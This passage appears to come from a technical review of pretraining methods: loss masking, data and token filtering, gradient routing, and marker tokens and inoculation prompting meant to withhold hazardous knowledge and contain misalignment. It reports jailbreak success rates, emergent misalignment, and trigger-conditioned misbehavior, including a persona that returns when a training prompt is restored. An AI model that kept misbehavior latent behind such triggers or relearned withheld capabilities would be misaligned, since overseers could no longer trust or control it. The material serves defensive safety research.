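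The explanation probably lies in the tokens that do count. Suppose 100 answers have reached a point where a new sentence begins, and the model can't tell these points apart. The next word is the author's name in 60 answers, "She" in 30 and "Her" in 10. With the full loss, the model does best by giving these words probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. With the names masked, the total loss is

L = −30 · ln p(She) − 10 · ln p(Her)

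which is lowest when "She" has a probability of 0.75, "Her" 0.25 and the name 0. Every time "She" is the target, the gradient pushes down the scores of all other words, including the name. With the full loss, the 60 cases where the name is the target would push it back up, but the mask removes them.

A mask therefore neither encourages nor discourages a word at the masked position, but over a whole dataset it does discourage the word. Wherever another word could have come next, the model is trained as if the masked word never occurred. This works for names because a pronoun usually fits in the same place. The suppression should be much weaker where only a name would fit, such as after "The author's full name is", because the data contains few unmasked alternatives there. The experiment didn't test such cases separately. It counted how often names appeared in ordinary answers, so it shows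 that the model avoids names, not that it can't write them.

The same effect would occur in the Reddit experiment. After a toxic sentence, the next sentence counts toward the loss only if it is harmless, so the masked model overestimates how often people answer insults calmly. This bias is useful in a chatbot, but it could be a problem if a developer wants the model to predict how a thread will continue.

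### Whether reading and writing really separate

A linear probe is a narrow measure of understanding. It shows that a simple classifier trained on thousands of labeled examples can detect toxicity from the hidden states, but not that the model uses this information when it writes or could explain why a comment is offensive. The generation test is also narrow, because the models always chose the most likely token. An insult with a probability of 40% would never appear if a harmless word had 50%, though it would appear often under the random sampling that many chatbots use.

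Saldaña Ulloa (2026), in *Reading Without a Reader*, objects more generally that no pair of output scores can isolate a language model's comprehension or production, because both scores come from the same next-token probabilities. For example, if a model that always picks the most likely token writes the right word, it must also give that word a higher probability than a wrong one in a comparison. Such tests therefore can't find a model that writes correctly but reads badly. SLUNG is meant to produce the reverse, a model that reads well but doesn't write, which this example doesn't rule out. The probes also avoid the objection, because they use hidden states instead of outputs. The objection applies more to the names experiment, since both of its measures come from the same generated answers.

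No one seems to have directly replicated SLUNG in a larger model yet. The closest evidence comes from finished chat models of 8 to 32 billion parameters. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026), Orgad, Wei and colleagues looked for parameters that supported harmful answers but mattered little for ordinary tasks, and set those they found, about 0.0005% to 0.001% of the total, to zero. Harmful answers became much less common, even under jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting around a model's safety training. The altered models could still recognize harmful requests and explain the risks.

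The result supports the general claim that a model can recognize harmful text without being able to produce it well. It is weaker support for SLUNG, because the two abilities were much more clearly separated in models with safety training than in their pretrained versions, and SLUNG would have to separate them through the pretraining loss itself. Orgad and colleagues also found that fine-tuning on harmful examples largely restored the models' ability to write harmful answers. A model trained with SLUNG might be just as easy to retrain, since it already represents toxic text well and would only need to learn to write it.

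Wang and colleagues left resistance to jailbreaks for future work. They argue that a proper test requires applying SLUNG from the start of pretraining, so that no toxic text gets the ordinary loss. Li and colleagues tested jailbreaks on their own models, which were trained with the full loss on all text, including 4chan text. Hostile prompts succeeded 82% of the time against the model with 10% 4chan text and 80% against the clean one, so better recognition of toxicity gave no protection by itself. Steering the hidden states away from toxicity during generation lowered the rates to 38.5% for the 4chan model and 46% for the clean one. With only 200 prompts, this difference could be due to chance.

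## Withholding medical knowledge during pretraining

A developer who masks insults still wants the model to understand them, but may not want it to understand instructions for growing a dangerous virus at all. Masking the loss on those instructions is risky because the model can still learn from them as context. Training a finished model to refuse leaves the knowledge in its parameters, where users can reach it with jailbreaks or further fine-tuning. This risk is greatest for open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain.

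### Filtering whole documents

The simplest way to withhold knowledge is to drop the documents that contain it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens and tried to keep out biology that could help someone build a weapon. Their stricter filter dropped every document with two or more words from a list of technical terms, about 8% of the pretraining documents. The resulting models kept their general abilities but did no better than guessing on one version of a hazardous-biology test. They also resisted fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of related scientific text, over ten times as much as safeguards added after pretraining could withstand.

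In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) used a classifier to remove harmful text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the pretraining data. This cut the model's accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities by 33% relative to chance. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), filtering seems to work better for broad fields of knowledge like these than for narrow behaviors.

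Filtering whole documents is imprecise, however. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) note in *Beyond Data Filtering* that the classifier from O'Brien and colleagues' study finds 98% of the hazardous biology material, but only 44% of what it flags is hazardous. A document filter can also miss a few dangerous sentences in an otherwise harmless page, and models learn from such fragments. GPT-2, for example, learned some French from English web pages that occasionally quoted a French sentence.

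Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead. They chose medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge because their models, with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to do anything dangerous even without a filter. They aimed to minimize the models' medical knowledge while preserving their knowledge of biology. They counted symptoms, treatments, human physiology and virology as medicine, but not psychology, public health or childcare.

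The training text was FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. About 77% of its documents contained medical tokens. A document classifier flagged 18% of the documents, and only half of the tokens in those were medical. Removing whole documents instead of individual tokens would therefore discard a lot of harmless text and still leave medical tokens in the rest.

### Labeling tokens

Token filtering needs a label for every token, and people can't label billions of tokens by hand. Rathi and Radford started from an existing sparse autoencoder for Google's Gemma 2 9B. The autoencoder is a network that rewrites the model's hidden state as a combination of a few active features from a set of about 16,000. Many features respond to a recognizable topic, such as pharmaceutical research. One language model wrote a description of each feature, and another judged whether the description was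 medical. The researchers discarded features whose descriptions fit poorly, which left 600 medical features.

They labeled a token as medical if at least two of these features were active on it at four or more standard deviations above their average. They then extended the label to any neighboring token on which at least one medical feature was active at all, and repeated this until no more tokens were added. The extension matters because medical knowledge is expressed in phrases. In "insert the catheter", only "catheter" is obviously medical, but the filter should catch the whole instruction.

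Running a 9-billion-parameter model over the whole corpus would have taken too much compute, so they used these labels to train a smaller classifier on 8.2 million tokens. It combines the hidden states of two small language models, one processing text forward and the other backward, because a word like "virus" can be a medical or a computer security term depending on context. The final version, with 224 million parameters, reached an F1 score of 0.894 on test data. F1 combines the share of medical tokens the classifier finds with the share of its flags that are correct, and its maximum is 1. A general-purpose model with 395 million parameters scored 0.812.

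The researchers then handled the flagged tokens in one of two ways. Suppose the classifier flags "insert the catheter" in the sentence "She will insert the catheter after lunch".

| Treatment | Words the model learns to predict | What it reads before predicting "after" |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | all of them | She will insert the catheter |
| Loss mask | She, will, after, lunch | She will insert the catheter |
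| Removal | She, will, after, lunch | She will, then three placeholders |

### Token filtering against document filtering

To compare token filtering with document filtering, Rathi and Radford varied how much text each classifier flagged, from 3% to 50% of all tokens, and trained a 521-million-parameter model for each setting. When the two methods made predictions of medical text equally worse, token filtering did less harm to predictions of biology text.

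They express the effect of a filter as a slowdown:

slowdown = compute used to train the filtered model / compute an unfiltered model needs to reach the same medical loss

At 1.8 billion parameters, the slowdown was about 30-fold for document filtering and over 7,000-fold for token removal. The researchers plot loss masking separately and don't state a number for it, but their curve shows a larger slowdown than document filtering at every model size.

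The 7,000-fold figure needs some caution because it seems to extend the unfiltered models' trend well beyond the data. Training text grew in proportion to model size, so compute grew with the square of the size. An unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute would have about 22 million parameters, but the smallest model in the series had 61 million. Document filtering's 30-fold slowdown corresponds to about 330 million parameters, which is within the range. The slowdown also grew with model size for both kinds of filtering, and that trend doesn't depend on the extrapolation for the largest models.

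Loss on medical text is also a slightly unfair measure, because a loss mask acts on it directly. A model could be bad at predicting medical articles and still answer medical questions. Rathi and Radford therefore trained the 1.8-billion-parameter models to answer multiple-choice questions. On questions from Indian medical entrance exams and the US medical licensing exam, the filtered models scored about as well as guessing. Token filtering lowered biology scores slightly and did not affect scores in other subjects.

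They also trained the models to chat and had Claude Sonnet 4 rate their answers to common health questions. According to the paper's text, the token-filtered models' answers were 4 times less relevant and coherent than the unfiltered model's and 10 times less correct. The caption of the matching figure gives 3 times and up to 20 times instead, and the rest of the paper doesn't resolve the discrepancy. It is safer to use the smaller factor for each measure, about 3 for relevance and coherence and about 10 for correctness.

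The loss of medical knowledge shows in the models' answers to a question about how adults usually get botulism. The unfiltered model described contaminated food. The model trained with a loss mask gave bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes, and the model trained with removal wrote about cell division.

### What a masked model can still read

Loss masking and removal exclude exactly the same tokens from the loss, but masking keeps them in the input. Any difference between the resulting models must therefore come from having those tokens as context during training.

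Rathi and Radford fine-tuned each 1.8-billion-parameter model on medical research articles until it predicted medical text as well as the unfiltered model. For comparison, they took an unfiltered model and applied RMU, an unlearning method that trains a finished model to scramble its hidden states on unwanted text. The table shows how many fine-tuning tokens each model needed, as a multiple of the number the unlearned model needed.

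| Model | Fine-tuning tokens needed |
|---|---|
| Unlearned with RMU | 1 |
| Document filtering | 1.5 |
| Loss mask | 3 |
| Removal | 13 |

Removal withstood fine-tuning more than four times as long as the loss mask did, probably because gradient still reaches masked tokens through attention. Over billions of tokens, the masked model can learn which medical words go together and what kinds of ordinary text follow them, so fine-tuning only has to teach it to write the words. The removal model has seen only placeholders in those positions and has much more to learn. In the toxic-text research, the same mechanism let a model answer questions about authors whose names it had read but never been trained to write. The mask was meant to allow that kind of learning, whereas a mask on medical text is meant to withhold the knowledge.

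Rathi and Radford anticipated that a masked model might learn something about medical tokens from context, but they didn't test whether this explains the gap. One way to test this would be to keep the medical words readable but block the gradient that flows back to them through attention, as Chai and colleagues did to save computation. If the masked model then took as long to retrain as the removal model, that gradient would be the cause of the gap.

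The starting loss can't explain the ranking, since the unlearned model began with about three times the removal model's loss on medical text yet recovered within a few steps. But relearning speed depends on more than how much knowledge is missing. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) describes a change to a model's attention parameters that alters how fast it relearns without changing its outputs. This change could reverse the ranking of O'Brien and colleagues' models.

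Adding a reversed loss to filtering can make a model more resistant to medical fine-tuning than filtering alone does. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) trained a model on filtered text but interleaved steps that raised its loss on medical text. At 1 billion parameters, the model needed over 20 times as many fine-tuning tokens as a model with filtering alone to match an unfiltered model on medical articles. Filtering alone leaves a model able to learn medicine at a normal pace, but the reversed loss seems to leave it at a worse starting point.

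The text a model is given during pretraining also affects how well it learns to refuse. Rathi and Radford trained the chat models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary requests, then tested them on new examples of both. The removal model refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing notably more ordinary requests. The masked model refused health questions slightly less often than the unfiltered model. The model trained with document filtering refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions.

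They explain the removal model's result by the same contrast between familiar and unfamiliar words that lets filtered models recognize medical text. A question about botulism contains words that hardly ever appeared in the removal model's training text. The masked model's training text constantly included those words as context, so they stand out less. The document-filtered model probably does worst because the documents that passed the filter gave it many medical words, both as context and as words to predict, but didn't teach it enough medicine to recognize the subject.

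The masked model's small deficit may not be meaningful. In a second version of the test, the models had to produce a single refusal token instead of a sentence. The masked model did as well as the unfiltered one, and the model trained with removal still did clearly better than both.

Telling familiar words from unfamiliar ones doesn't help a model distinguish between medical topics. Rathi and Radford trained linear probes to tell neurology papers from infectious disease papers. Probes on token-filtered models did much worse than probes on the unfiltered model or the document-filtered one, although all of them could separate medical from non-medical text. A developer would therefore have trouble training a token-filtered model to refuse questions about infectious disease but discuss neurology. Rathi and Radford ran this test only on 61-million-parameter models, and the gap might close in larger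 ones, as it did between filtered and unfiltered models on the easier task of spotting medical text.

No filter prevents a model from using information in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could use hazardous knowledge when the prompt contained it, for instance from a search tool. A masked model may do this better than a removal model, since such text still appeared in its context during pretraining, but Rathi and Radford didn't compare the two on this ability.

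### When the labels are wrong

The classifier disagreed with the autoencoder's labels on 11% of tokens. To see how much such errors matter, Rathi and Radford flipped some of its labels at random and trained models of up to 521 million parameters on the results. If the classifier's accuracy is a and they flip a share r of its labels, then

error rate = 1 − a(1 − r) − r(1 − a)

With a = 0.89, flipping a tenth of the labels raises the error rate from 11% to 18.8%. The increase is less than ten points because some flips correct a mistake. The slowdown on medicine fell steeply with the first additional errors and then leveled off, so slightly worse labels weaken a filter most when it is already good.

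A developer with a mediocre classifier can compensate by flagging more text. Suppose 200 of every 1,000 tokens are medical. A filter that flags 200 tokens, 160 of them medical, leaves 40 medical tokens among the remaining 800, or 5%. A lower threshold might flag 500 tokens, including 195 of the medical ones. That leaves only 5 medical tokens among 500, or 1%, but the model also loses 305 harmless tokens. Rathi and Radford found that such aggressive filters hurt performance on everything at a given model size. Larger models came closer to the ideal of knowing everything except medicine, because they can learn general subjects from the harmless text that is left.

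The labels used to train the classifier can be fairly crude. Giving every token the label of its whole sentence or document produced a token classifier that filtered only slightly worse. In another test, a classifier built on 13-million-parameter models labeled the training data for the 224-million-parameter version. The larger classifier became more accurate than the smaller one when the labels were for tokens, but less accurate when they were for documents.

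Starting the loss mask 40% of the way through pretraining made it about ten times less effective than starting it at the beginning, so a developer can't easily train on everything at first and apply the mask only in the later stages.

Random label flips are milder than the errors of a real classifier, which tends to miss the same kinds of text repeatedly. If it misses medical advice written in slang, for example, the language model trains on plenty of it. Rathi and Radford also raise the possibility that much larger models could learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the classifier misses, which would reverse the favorable trend with scale.

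### Sending gradients to a removable part

Missed labels are the main argument for gradient routing, which Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues introduced in *Gradient Routing* (2024). Unlike a loss mask, gradient routing keeps the gradient from an unwanted prediction but lets it change only a chosen part of the network, which the developer deletes after training.

Cloud and colleagues first tried this on a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories. They wanted to remove its ability to predict stories that mention forests or trees, which made up a fifth of the data. They added neurons, reduced the learning rate of the original ones in the same layers for selected tokens in forest stories, and deleted the added neurons at the end. Brief training on other stories then repaired some of the damage.

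When the researchers had labels for every forest story, ordinary filtering held up best against retraining. When some labels were missing, gradient routing did better than filtering, even after they retrained the model on 64 forest stories. But gradient routing worsened the model's performance on the other stories, and the decline grew with the amount of text they routed.

The effect behind this tolerance is called absorption. Training on labeled stories first builds features for forests in the removable neurons. These neurons stay active when the model reads an unlabeled forest story and help to predict it. Better predictions shrink the gradient, so the rest of the network is under less pressure to learn about forests. Filtering lacks this protection because every forest story it misses trains the whole model.

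Absorption can extend from a few words to the wider subject they belong to. In a model with 0.7 billion parameters, Cloud and colleagues routed only 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "DNA". After they deleted the region, repaired the model and retrained it on two virology texts, its loss was 0.182 higher than before the deletion on virology and 0.032 higher on general text. With the 20 tokens excluded from the measurement, the increase on virology was still 0.171, so the model had also become worse at predicting other words in virology texts.

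Shilov and colleagues developed a stricter version called Selective Gradient Masking. In each layer of their largest model, they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 neurons for the unwanted subject. They treated three kinds of text differently.

| Text | Active during prediction | Parameters that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Labeled as unwanted | whole network | reserved part only |
| Confidently labeled as safe | everything except the reserved part | everything except the reserved part |
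| Unlabeled | whole network | whole network |

Training on safe text with the reserved part switched off prepares the model for that part's deletion. The other main change is where the gradient is blocked. Cloud and colleagues blocked it at the outputs of certain neurons, which also disturbed the gradients of earlier layers and let unwanted text update some parameters that stay in the model. For unwanted text, Shilov and colleagues calculated all the gradients normally and then discarded those for parameters outside the reserved part.

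They compared the methods by trying to remove Spanish from a small model trained on English and Spanish stories, with some of the Spanish left unlabeled. At every nonzero rate of missed labels, their method removed more Spanish than either filtering or the 2024 version of gradient routing. It also preserved English better than the 2024 version, though not as well as filtering. With 1% of the Spanish unlabeled, its final English loss was about the same as a filtered model's 80% of the way through training.

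They also estimated how much the model learned from the missed text. With 20% of the Spanish unlabeled, the model trained on 144 million missed tokens. After deletion, it was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, or 0.7% as many. With filtering, the figure is 100% by definition. Leakage from the missed text shrank as models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters. Gradients from Spanish text with no masking applied fell mostly on the reserved part, as absorption predicts.

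Spanish is an easy case because it shares few words with English. In a harder test on Wikipedia, Shilov and colleagues trained models of 254 million parameters and tried to remove biology, using imperfect labels from Wikipedia's own topic classifier. A weak filter dropped only biology articles, and a strict one also dropped medicine, chemistry and the environment. The first three columns of results show how much less compute an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss, so a high number is good for biology and bad elsewhere. The last column shows how many biology tokens each model needed in fine-tuning to catch up with the unfiltered one.

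| Method | Biology | Related subjects | General knowledge | Tokens to relearn biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% | 92 million |
| Selective Gradient Masking | 99% | 38% | 5% | 92 million |

The effect of unlearning with RMU lasted for only 13 million tokens of retraining. The filters have negative values for general knowledge because the filtered models trained on more general text in place of the removed text. Selective Gradient Masking removed the most biology knowledge and kept much more knowledge of related subjects than the strict filter, but lost a little general knowledge. It resisted retraining no better than the strict filter, and it roughly matched the weak filter when compared with less-trained filtered models of equal general ability.

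The filters in both routing studies drop whole stories or articles, and no one seems to have compared gradient routing with token removal on the same data, so these results don't show that routing is better. Token removal can catch a medical phrase in a cookery article if the classifier flags it. Routing with article labels can't single out the phrase, but absorption may send some of what the model learns from it to the part that the developer deletes.

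Routing could also give a developer two models from one training run, with the full version available only to vetted users. In the standard setup of Selective Gradient Masking, the full version did only as well on biology as an unfiltered model trained with 15% of the compute, because so few parameters had learned the subject. A looser setup that reserved more neurons for biology and let biology text update some shared parameters raised this to 70%. Deleting the reserved neurons still lowered it to 12%. Another way to keep the knowledge available is to put it behind a marker token.

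*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) adds a separate removable module for each sensitive subject, such as virology or cybersecurity. Across models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, removing a module had about the same effect as filtering out its subject, and one training run replaced five. When the researchers hid half of the labels, their method removed the sensitive subjects much more thoroughly than filtering did. But they tested retraining with only about half a million tokens, compared with 300 million in O'Brien and colleagues' study.

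Anthropic, which collaborated on the method, has not applied it to its Claude models and warns that some dangerous knowledge may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate. Missed labels also remain a problem when they follow a pattern, as they are more likely to in practice. Roland and colleagues list this as an open question. The routing experiments mostly hid labels at random, so the unlabeled text resembled the labeled text and the model could use the same features for both. But if a classifier misses a whole branch of virology, the removable part of the model may never develop the features needed to absorb that knowledge.

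## Marking hazardous text with a token the model never learns to write

The loss masks on toxic and medical text covered the unwanted words themselves. A developer can instead place a marker token beside the hazardous text, mask only the marker, and train on the text with the full loss. The model learns to write the hazardous text after reading the marker, but it never learns to write the marker itself. When people use the model without the marker, it should not write the hazardous text.

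| Design | Mask on ordinary text | Mask on the marker | Mask on hazardous text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous text masked | 1 | no marker | 0 |
| Marker with full loss | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Marker with masked loss | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The marker changes the model's input without changing the loss on the bad text, like the reliability flag that Yuan and colleagues attached to wrong words. Korbak and colleagues also used markers in their conditional training, but they put one before every segment, good or bad.

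### Why developers mask the marker

Suppose that 20% of the training documents that reach a certain point continue with a hazardous sentence, always with a marker in front. When a fully trained model continues such a document on its own, the chance of a hazardous sentence is

P(hazardous) = P(marker) · P(hazardous | marker) + P(no marker) · P(hazardous | no marker)

If the marker counts toward the loss, the model writes it 20% of the time and a hazardous sentence follows each time. The total probability of a hazardous sentence is 0.2 · 1 + 0.8 · 0 = 0.2, the same as for a model trained without any marker. If the developer masks the marker, only the other 80% of continuations count at this position. Training on each of them lowers the marker's score, for the same reason that masked names became rare in the experiment on fictitious authors. P(marker) therefore falls toward 0, and so does the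 total probability of a hazardous sentence.

A developer could also block the marker whenever the model generates text, which sets P(marker) to 0 directly. Either way, the design works only if P(hazardous | no marker) is also close to 0. To meet this requirement, the model has to associate the hazardous text with the marker rather than with something else that appeared with it. Most of the problems in the experiments come from this requirement.

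### Inoculation prompting

The design grew out of inoculation prompting, which uses an ordinary instruction instead of a marker. The developer adds a request for the unwanted trait to the prompts in the fine-tuning data, then leaves the request out when the model is in use.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on math answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When every training prompt included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered ordinary questions in English but still often used capitals. When the instruction was to capitalize instead, the model answered in Spanish with normal capitalization.

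They suggest that the instruction makes the trait less surprising, which leaves less pressure on the model to change in general. The gradient illustrates this, since the push toward a correct token is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that token. If the model gives the first Spanish word of an answer a probability of 0.01 without the instruction and 0.95 with it, the instruction reduces the push toward that word from 0.99 to 0.05. The instruction doesn't mention capitals, so the model still has to learn those.

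The technique also reduces emergent misalignment, the broad harmful behavior that can appear after fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad example. A model fine-tuned to write insecure code may start giving dangerous medical advice. Tan and colleagues added "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts of three datasets that cause this problem, and misaligned answers became much rarer for all three. The models still learned the narrow habit, such as writing insecure code. On the insecure code dataset, telling the model that its code often contains a subtle error also worked, but a similar instruction that didn't mention the error did not.

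*Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea in four other settings, including training on code that passes the visible test but fails on other inputs. Instructions that more strongly elicited the bad behavior before training usually worked better, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 in four of five cases. A developer therefore has to know in advance which behavior to name. Two of the six models became more likely to misbehave when asked, and preliminary experiments suggested that the protection may weaken with longer training.

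A new marker token can't work this way at first because it has no meaning to the model. Tan and colleagues showed that training can supply the meaning. They taught a small Qwen model to answer in capitals when told "You are Alice" and in Spanish when told "You are Bob". When they then fine-tuned it on capitalized Spanish, "You are Bob" prevented the model from adopting Spanish about as well as a direct instruction did, but "You are Alice" worked less well against capitals.

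### Token Inoculation

*Mark, Don't Erase* (Lee, Han and Yun, 2026) applies this two-step approach to hazardous biology in a method called Token Inoculation. The method starts from a finished chat model, and both stages mask the loss at the marker.

In the first stage, the model continues pretraining on 5,000 biology documents and 10,000 Wikipedia articles. Software places the marker before the 40.5% of biology sentences that score above a hazard threshold. The score is only a rough guide to danger because it measures whether a sentence's wording is closer to laboratory manipulation or to clinical medicine. In one document, the software marks a harmless statement about which immune cells control a common virus.

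The second stage fine-tunes the model on 2,000 multiple-choice questions about the hazardous material, with the marker directly before each correct answer. The training data also includes about 7,000 harmless examples and 500 of the same questions without the marker, each paired with a refusal, so whether those 500 questions lead to an answer or a refusal depends on the marker.

The table shows Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy without the marker, averaged over three runs. General knowledge is a weighted average of its accuracy on MMLU questions about biology, virology and subjects outside science and technology. Plain refusal training uses the same harmless examples and refusals but no marked answers, and RMU is the unlearning method from the medical experiments.

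| Method | Hazardous biology | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 79.2 | 79.7 |
| Token Inoculation | 17.9 | 74.2 |
| Plain refusal training | 1.9 | 47.9 |
| RMU | 22.9 | 72.7 |

Plain refusal training suppressed the hazardous answers most, but the model also refused many harmless questions. This method's results varied widely between runs, so 47.9 is a rough figure. RMU came much closer to Token Inoculation on both averages. The main difference was in virology, the harmless subject nearest to the hazardous one. Token Inoculation kept 90% of the original accuracy there, while RMU kept about two thirds, judging by the paper's combined scores.

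On the other four models, hazardous accuracy ended between 17.4% and 30.2%. General knowledge fell from 71.9 to 56.2 on Llama 3.1-8B but rose slightly on Phi-4-14B. Token Inoculation still had the best combined score on every model.

The accuracy of 17.9% is below the 25% expected from guessing because the model mostly refuses, and a refusal counts as wrong. The difference between refusing and answering wrongly matters more when the model writes its own answers, because a wrong answer can still contain hazardous detail. In that format, the Token Inoculation model refused 87.9% of the hazardous questions, while the RMU model refused 0.4% and answered 91.2% incorrectly. Judge models found potentially usable hazardous detail in 6.9% of the Token Inoculation model's responses and 13.8% of the RMU model's. Plain refusal training had the lowest rate, at 3.5%. Token Inoculation didn't eliminate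 unnecessary refusals. The model refused 30.1% of the virology questions, compared with 48.2% after plain refusal training.

Continued pretraining and fine-tuning both contributed. When Lee and colleagues left the markers out of continued pretraining, accuracy on hazardous questions fell only to 36.9%. Fine-tuning alone taught the model that the marker turns refusal off, but the marker made words from the hazardous domain more likely in the model's later layers only after both stages.

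### Does a model need to know what it refuses?

Lee and colleagues argue that a model refuses more precisely when it knows the answers it must withhold. To test this, they changed the share of marked answers that were correct, from 30% to 100% in five steps, and kept everything else in fine-tuning the same. They measured

selectivity = 1 − (refusal rate on harmless questions / refusal rate on hazardous questions)

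A model that refuses 25% of harmless questions and 86% of hazardous ones has a selectivity of 0.71. Across 24 runs, selectivity rose with the model's accuracy on hazardous questions when the marker was present, with a rank correlation of 0.54. In a version with longer written answers, the correlation was 0.68 over 15 runs.

The experiment is better evidence than a comparison of unrelated models because the researchers controlled the training answers. But those answers may have changed more than the model's knowledge. Training on wrong answers after the marker can teach a model to give wrong answers in that position even if it retains the correct information, and it makes the marker's meaning less consistent. Accurate marked answers were associated with more selective refusals, but the results don't show that further pretraining on hazardous text would improve selectivity.

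Rathi and Radford's medical experiments suggest that a model needs more knowledge of a subject to draw finer distinctions within it. Removing medical text helped a model refuse health questions but made small models worse at telling medical topics apart. A model may not need to know a subject to refuse all questions about it, but it probably needs some knowledge of both hazardous and ordinary virology to separate them.

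### Who controls the marker

Token Inoculation assumes that the provider keeps the model's weights private and controls the software that prepares its input. In normal use, that software never adds the marker. A user who types it gains nothing, because the model learned to respond to a marker at the start of its own turn. In a test with typed markers, refusals of hazardous questions rose slightly, from 86.3% to 88.8%.

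The provider can also supply the marker, for example to vetted researchers. With the marker, accuracy on hazardous questions returned to 80.4%, and virology accuracy was exactly the same as the original model's. The marker still worked after an extra round of refusal training against jailbreaks. The model gave correct written answers to 1.3% of hazardous questions without the marker and 43.6% with it, close to the original model's 42.7%. A model given plain refusal training and the same extra round had no comparable way to restore its answers.

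### Inoculation Midtraining

A marker can also stand for a kind of behavior. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) gave a new token its meaning during midtraining and then used it to contain bad advice. Their base model was Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, which has 120 billion parameters.

The researchers first trained the model on 300 million tokens of synthetic documents and an equal amount of its earlier pretraining data. The documents describe AI systems that misbehave in a special mode named by the marker and behave well outside it. The loss mask is 0 at the marker and 1 elsewhere. The model then learned to chat from 200,000 ordinary conversations. Finally, the researchers fine-tuned it on 18,447 conversations containing risky medical, financial or sports advice, each with a system prompt that placed the model in the marked mode.

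They tested the model without the marker. Narrow misalignment is the rate of risky advice on new questions of the same kind, and broad misalignment is an average over six other tests, on topics such as deception and harmful requests.

| Model and system prompt | Narrow misalignment | Broad misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| No special midtraining, ordinary prompt | 0.49 | 0.41 |
| Inoculation Midtraining, ordinary prompt | 0.21 | 0.17 |
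| Inoculation Midtraining, prompts resembling the training prompt | 0.38 to 0.51 | 0.27 to 0.37 |

The midtraining more than halved both rates under an ordinary prompt. The same system prompts did not reduce misalignment without the midtraining. The midtraining was less effective at blocking harmless habits. When O'Brien and colleagues rewrote the risky advice in German, in verse, in capitals or in Shakespearean English, the model carried the style over to its ordinary answers to some degree.

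But much or all of the improvement disappeared with the similar prompts in the last row, although none of them contained the marker. Before the risky-advice fine-tuning, these prompts and the ordinary one all gave rates of 0.00 and 0.02. Fine-tuning therefore tied the bad advice partly to the general form or meaning of the training prompts.

The meaning researchers gave the marker explains only part of the benefit, because midtraining on documents about a special mode gave some protection even when the documents didn't link that mode to bad behavior. The researchers also trained models on documents in which the mode makes an AI relate everything to baking or to the Golden Gate Bridge, or changes nothing. These models were also less misaligned than the comparison model, by an average of 9 points on the narrow test and 13 on the broad ones.

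The method was also sensitive to its settings, which O'Brien and colleagues had tuned for the 120-billion-parameter model. It did not work consistently at 30 billion parameters, and at 550 billion it lowered broad misalignment but hardly changed narrow misalignment. More midtraining data didn't always help. In a separate series of 120-billion-parameter models, the rates rose from 0.26 and 0.19 with 300 million tokens of the synthetic documents to 0.38 and 0.26 with 1.8 billion. The researchers suggest that with so many examples, the model may learn the misbehavior more strongly than the condition attached to it.

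After fine-tuning, ordinary inoculation prompting, which needs no midtraining, gave lower narrow misalignment than midtraining, similar broad misalignment and better transfer of the harmless styles. Midtraining did better only when reinforcement learning rewarded dangerous advice alone. In that setting, the main midtrained model stayed safe outside the marked mode in every run, while inoculation prompting failed in at least one. When the reward also covered following formatting instructions, inoculation prompting again did better.

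### Training with and without the mask on the marker

O'Brien and colleagues tested the effect of the mask by training a second 120-billion-parameter model on the same data with the marker included in the loss. The two models were equally safe before the risky-advice fine-tuning. Afterward, the masked model was much safer under an ordinary prompt. It also picked up the writing styles about as well and kept slightly more general ability. O'Brien and colleagues consider the mask an important part of the method but can't explain why it helps.

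One possible cause, suggested by the calculation with the 20% of hazardous continuations, is that a model trained to predict the marker may write it in an answer and so put itself in the marked mode. But then the unmasked model should probably have misbehaved before the fine-tuning too. The risky-advice conversations also had the marker only in the system prompt, which didn't count toward the loss, so the fine-tuning didn't directly train the model to write it.

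Another possibility is that predicting the marker teaches the model to recognize the situations where the marker tends to appear. Fine-tuning on bad advice could then affect the model's behavior in all of those situations, even when the marker is missing. A model trained with the mask should be less likely to learn this connection. Blocking the marker while the unmasked model generates text would help separate the two explanations, since it would remove the harm only if the harm came from the model writing the marker itself.

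### Behavior that stays in the model

The main objection to all these methods is that the unwanted behavior remains in the model. When O'Brien and colleagues put the marker back in the system prompt, misalignment rose to about the level of a model without the special midtraining.

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) show that behavior tied to an instruction can return by accident. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on data that included 90 answers matching Hitler's biography, using an inoculation prompt about playing unexpected characters. In the format used for those 90 answers, a model trained without the prompt gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time. Most of the inoculated models did so at most 1% of the time, but close to 100% of the time when the training prompt was restored. Some prompts with the opposite instruction also brought the persona back. With a different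 inoculation prompt, the persona returned by accident much less often, so the problem depends heavily on wording.

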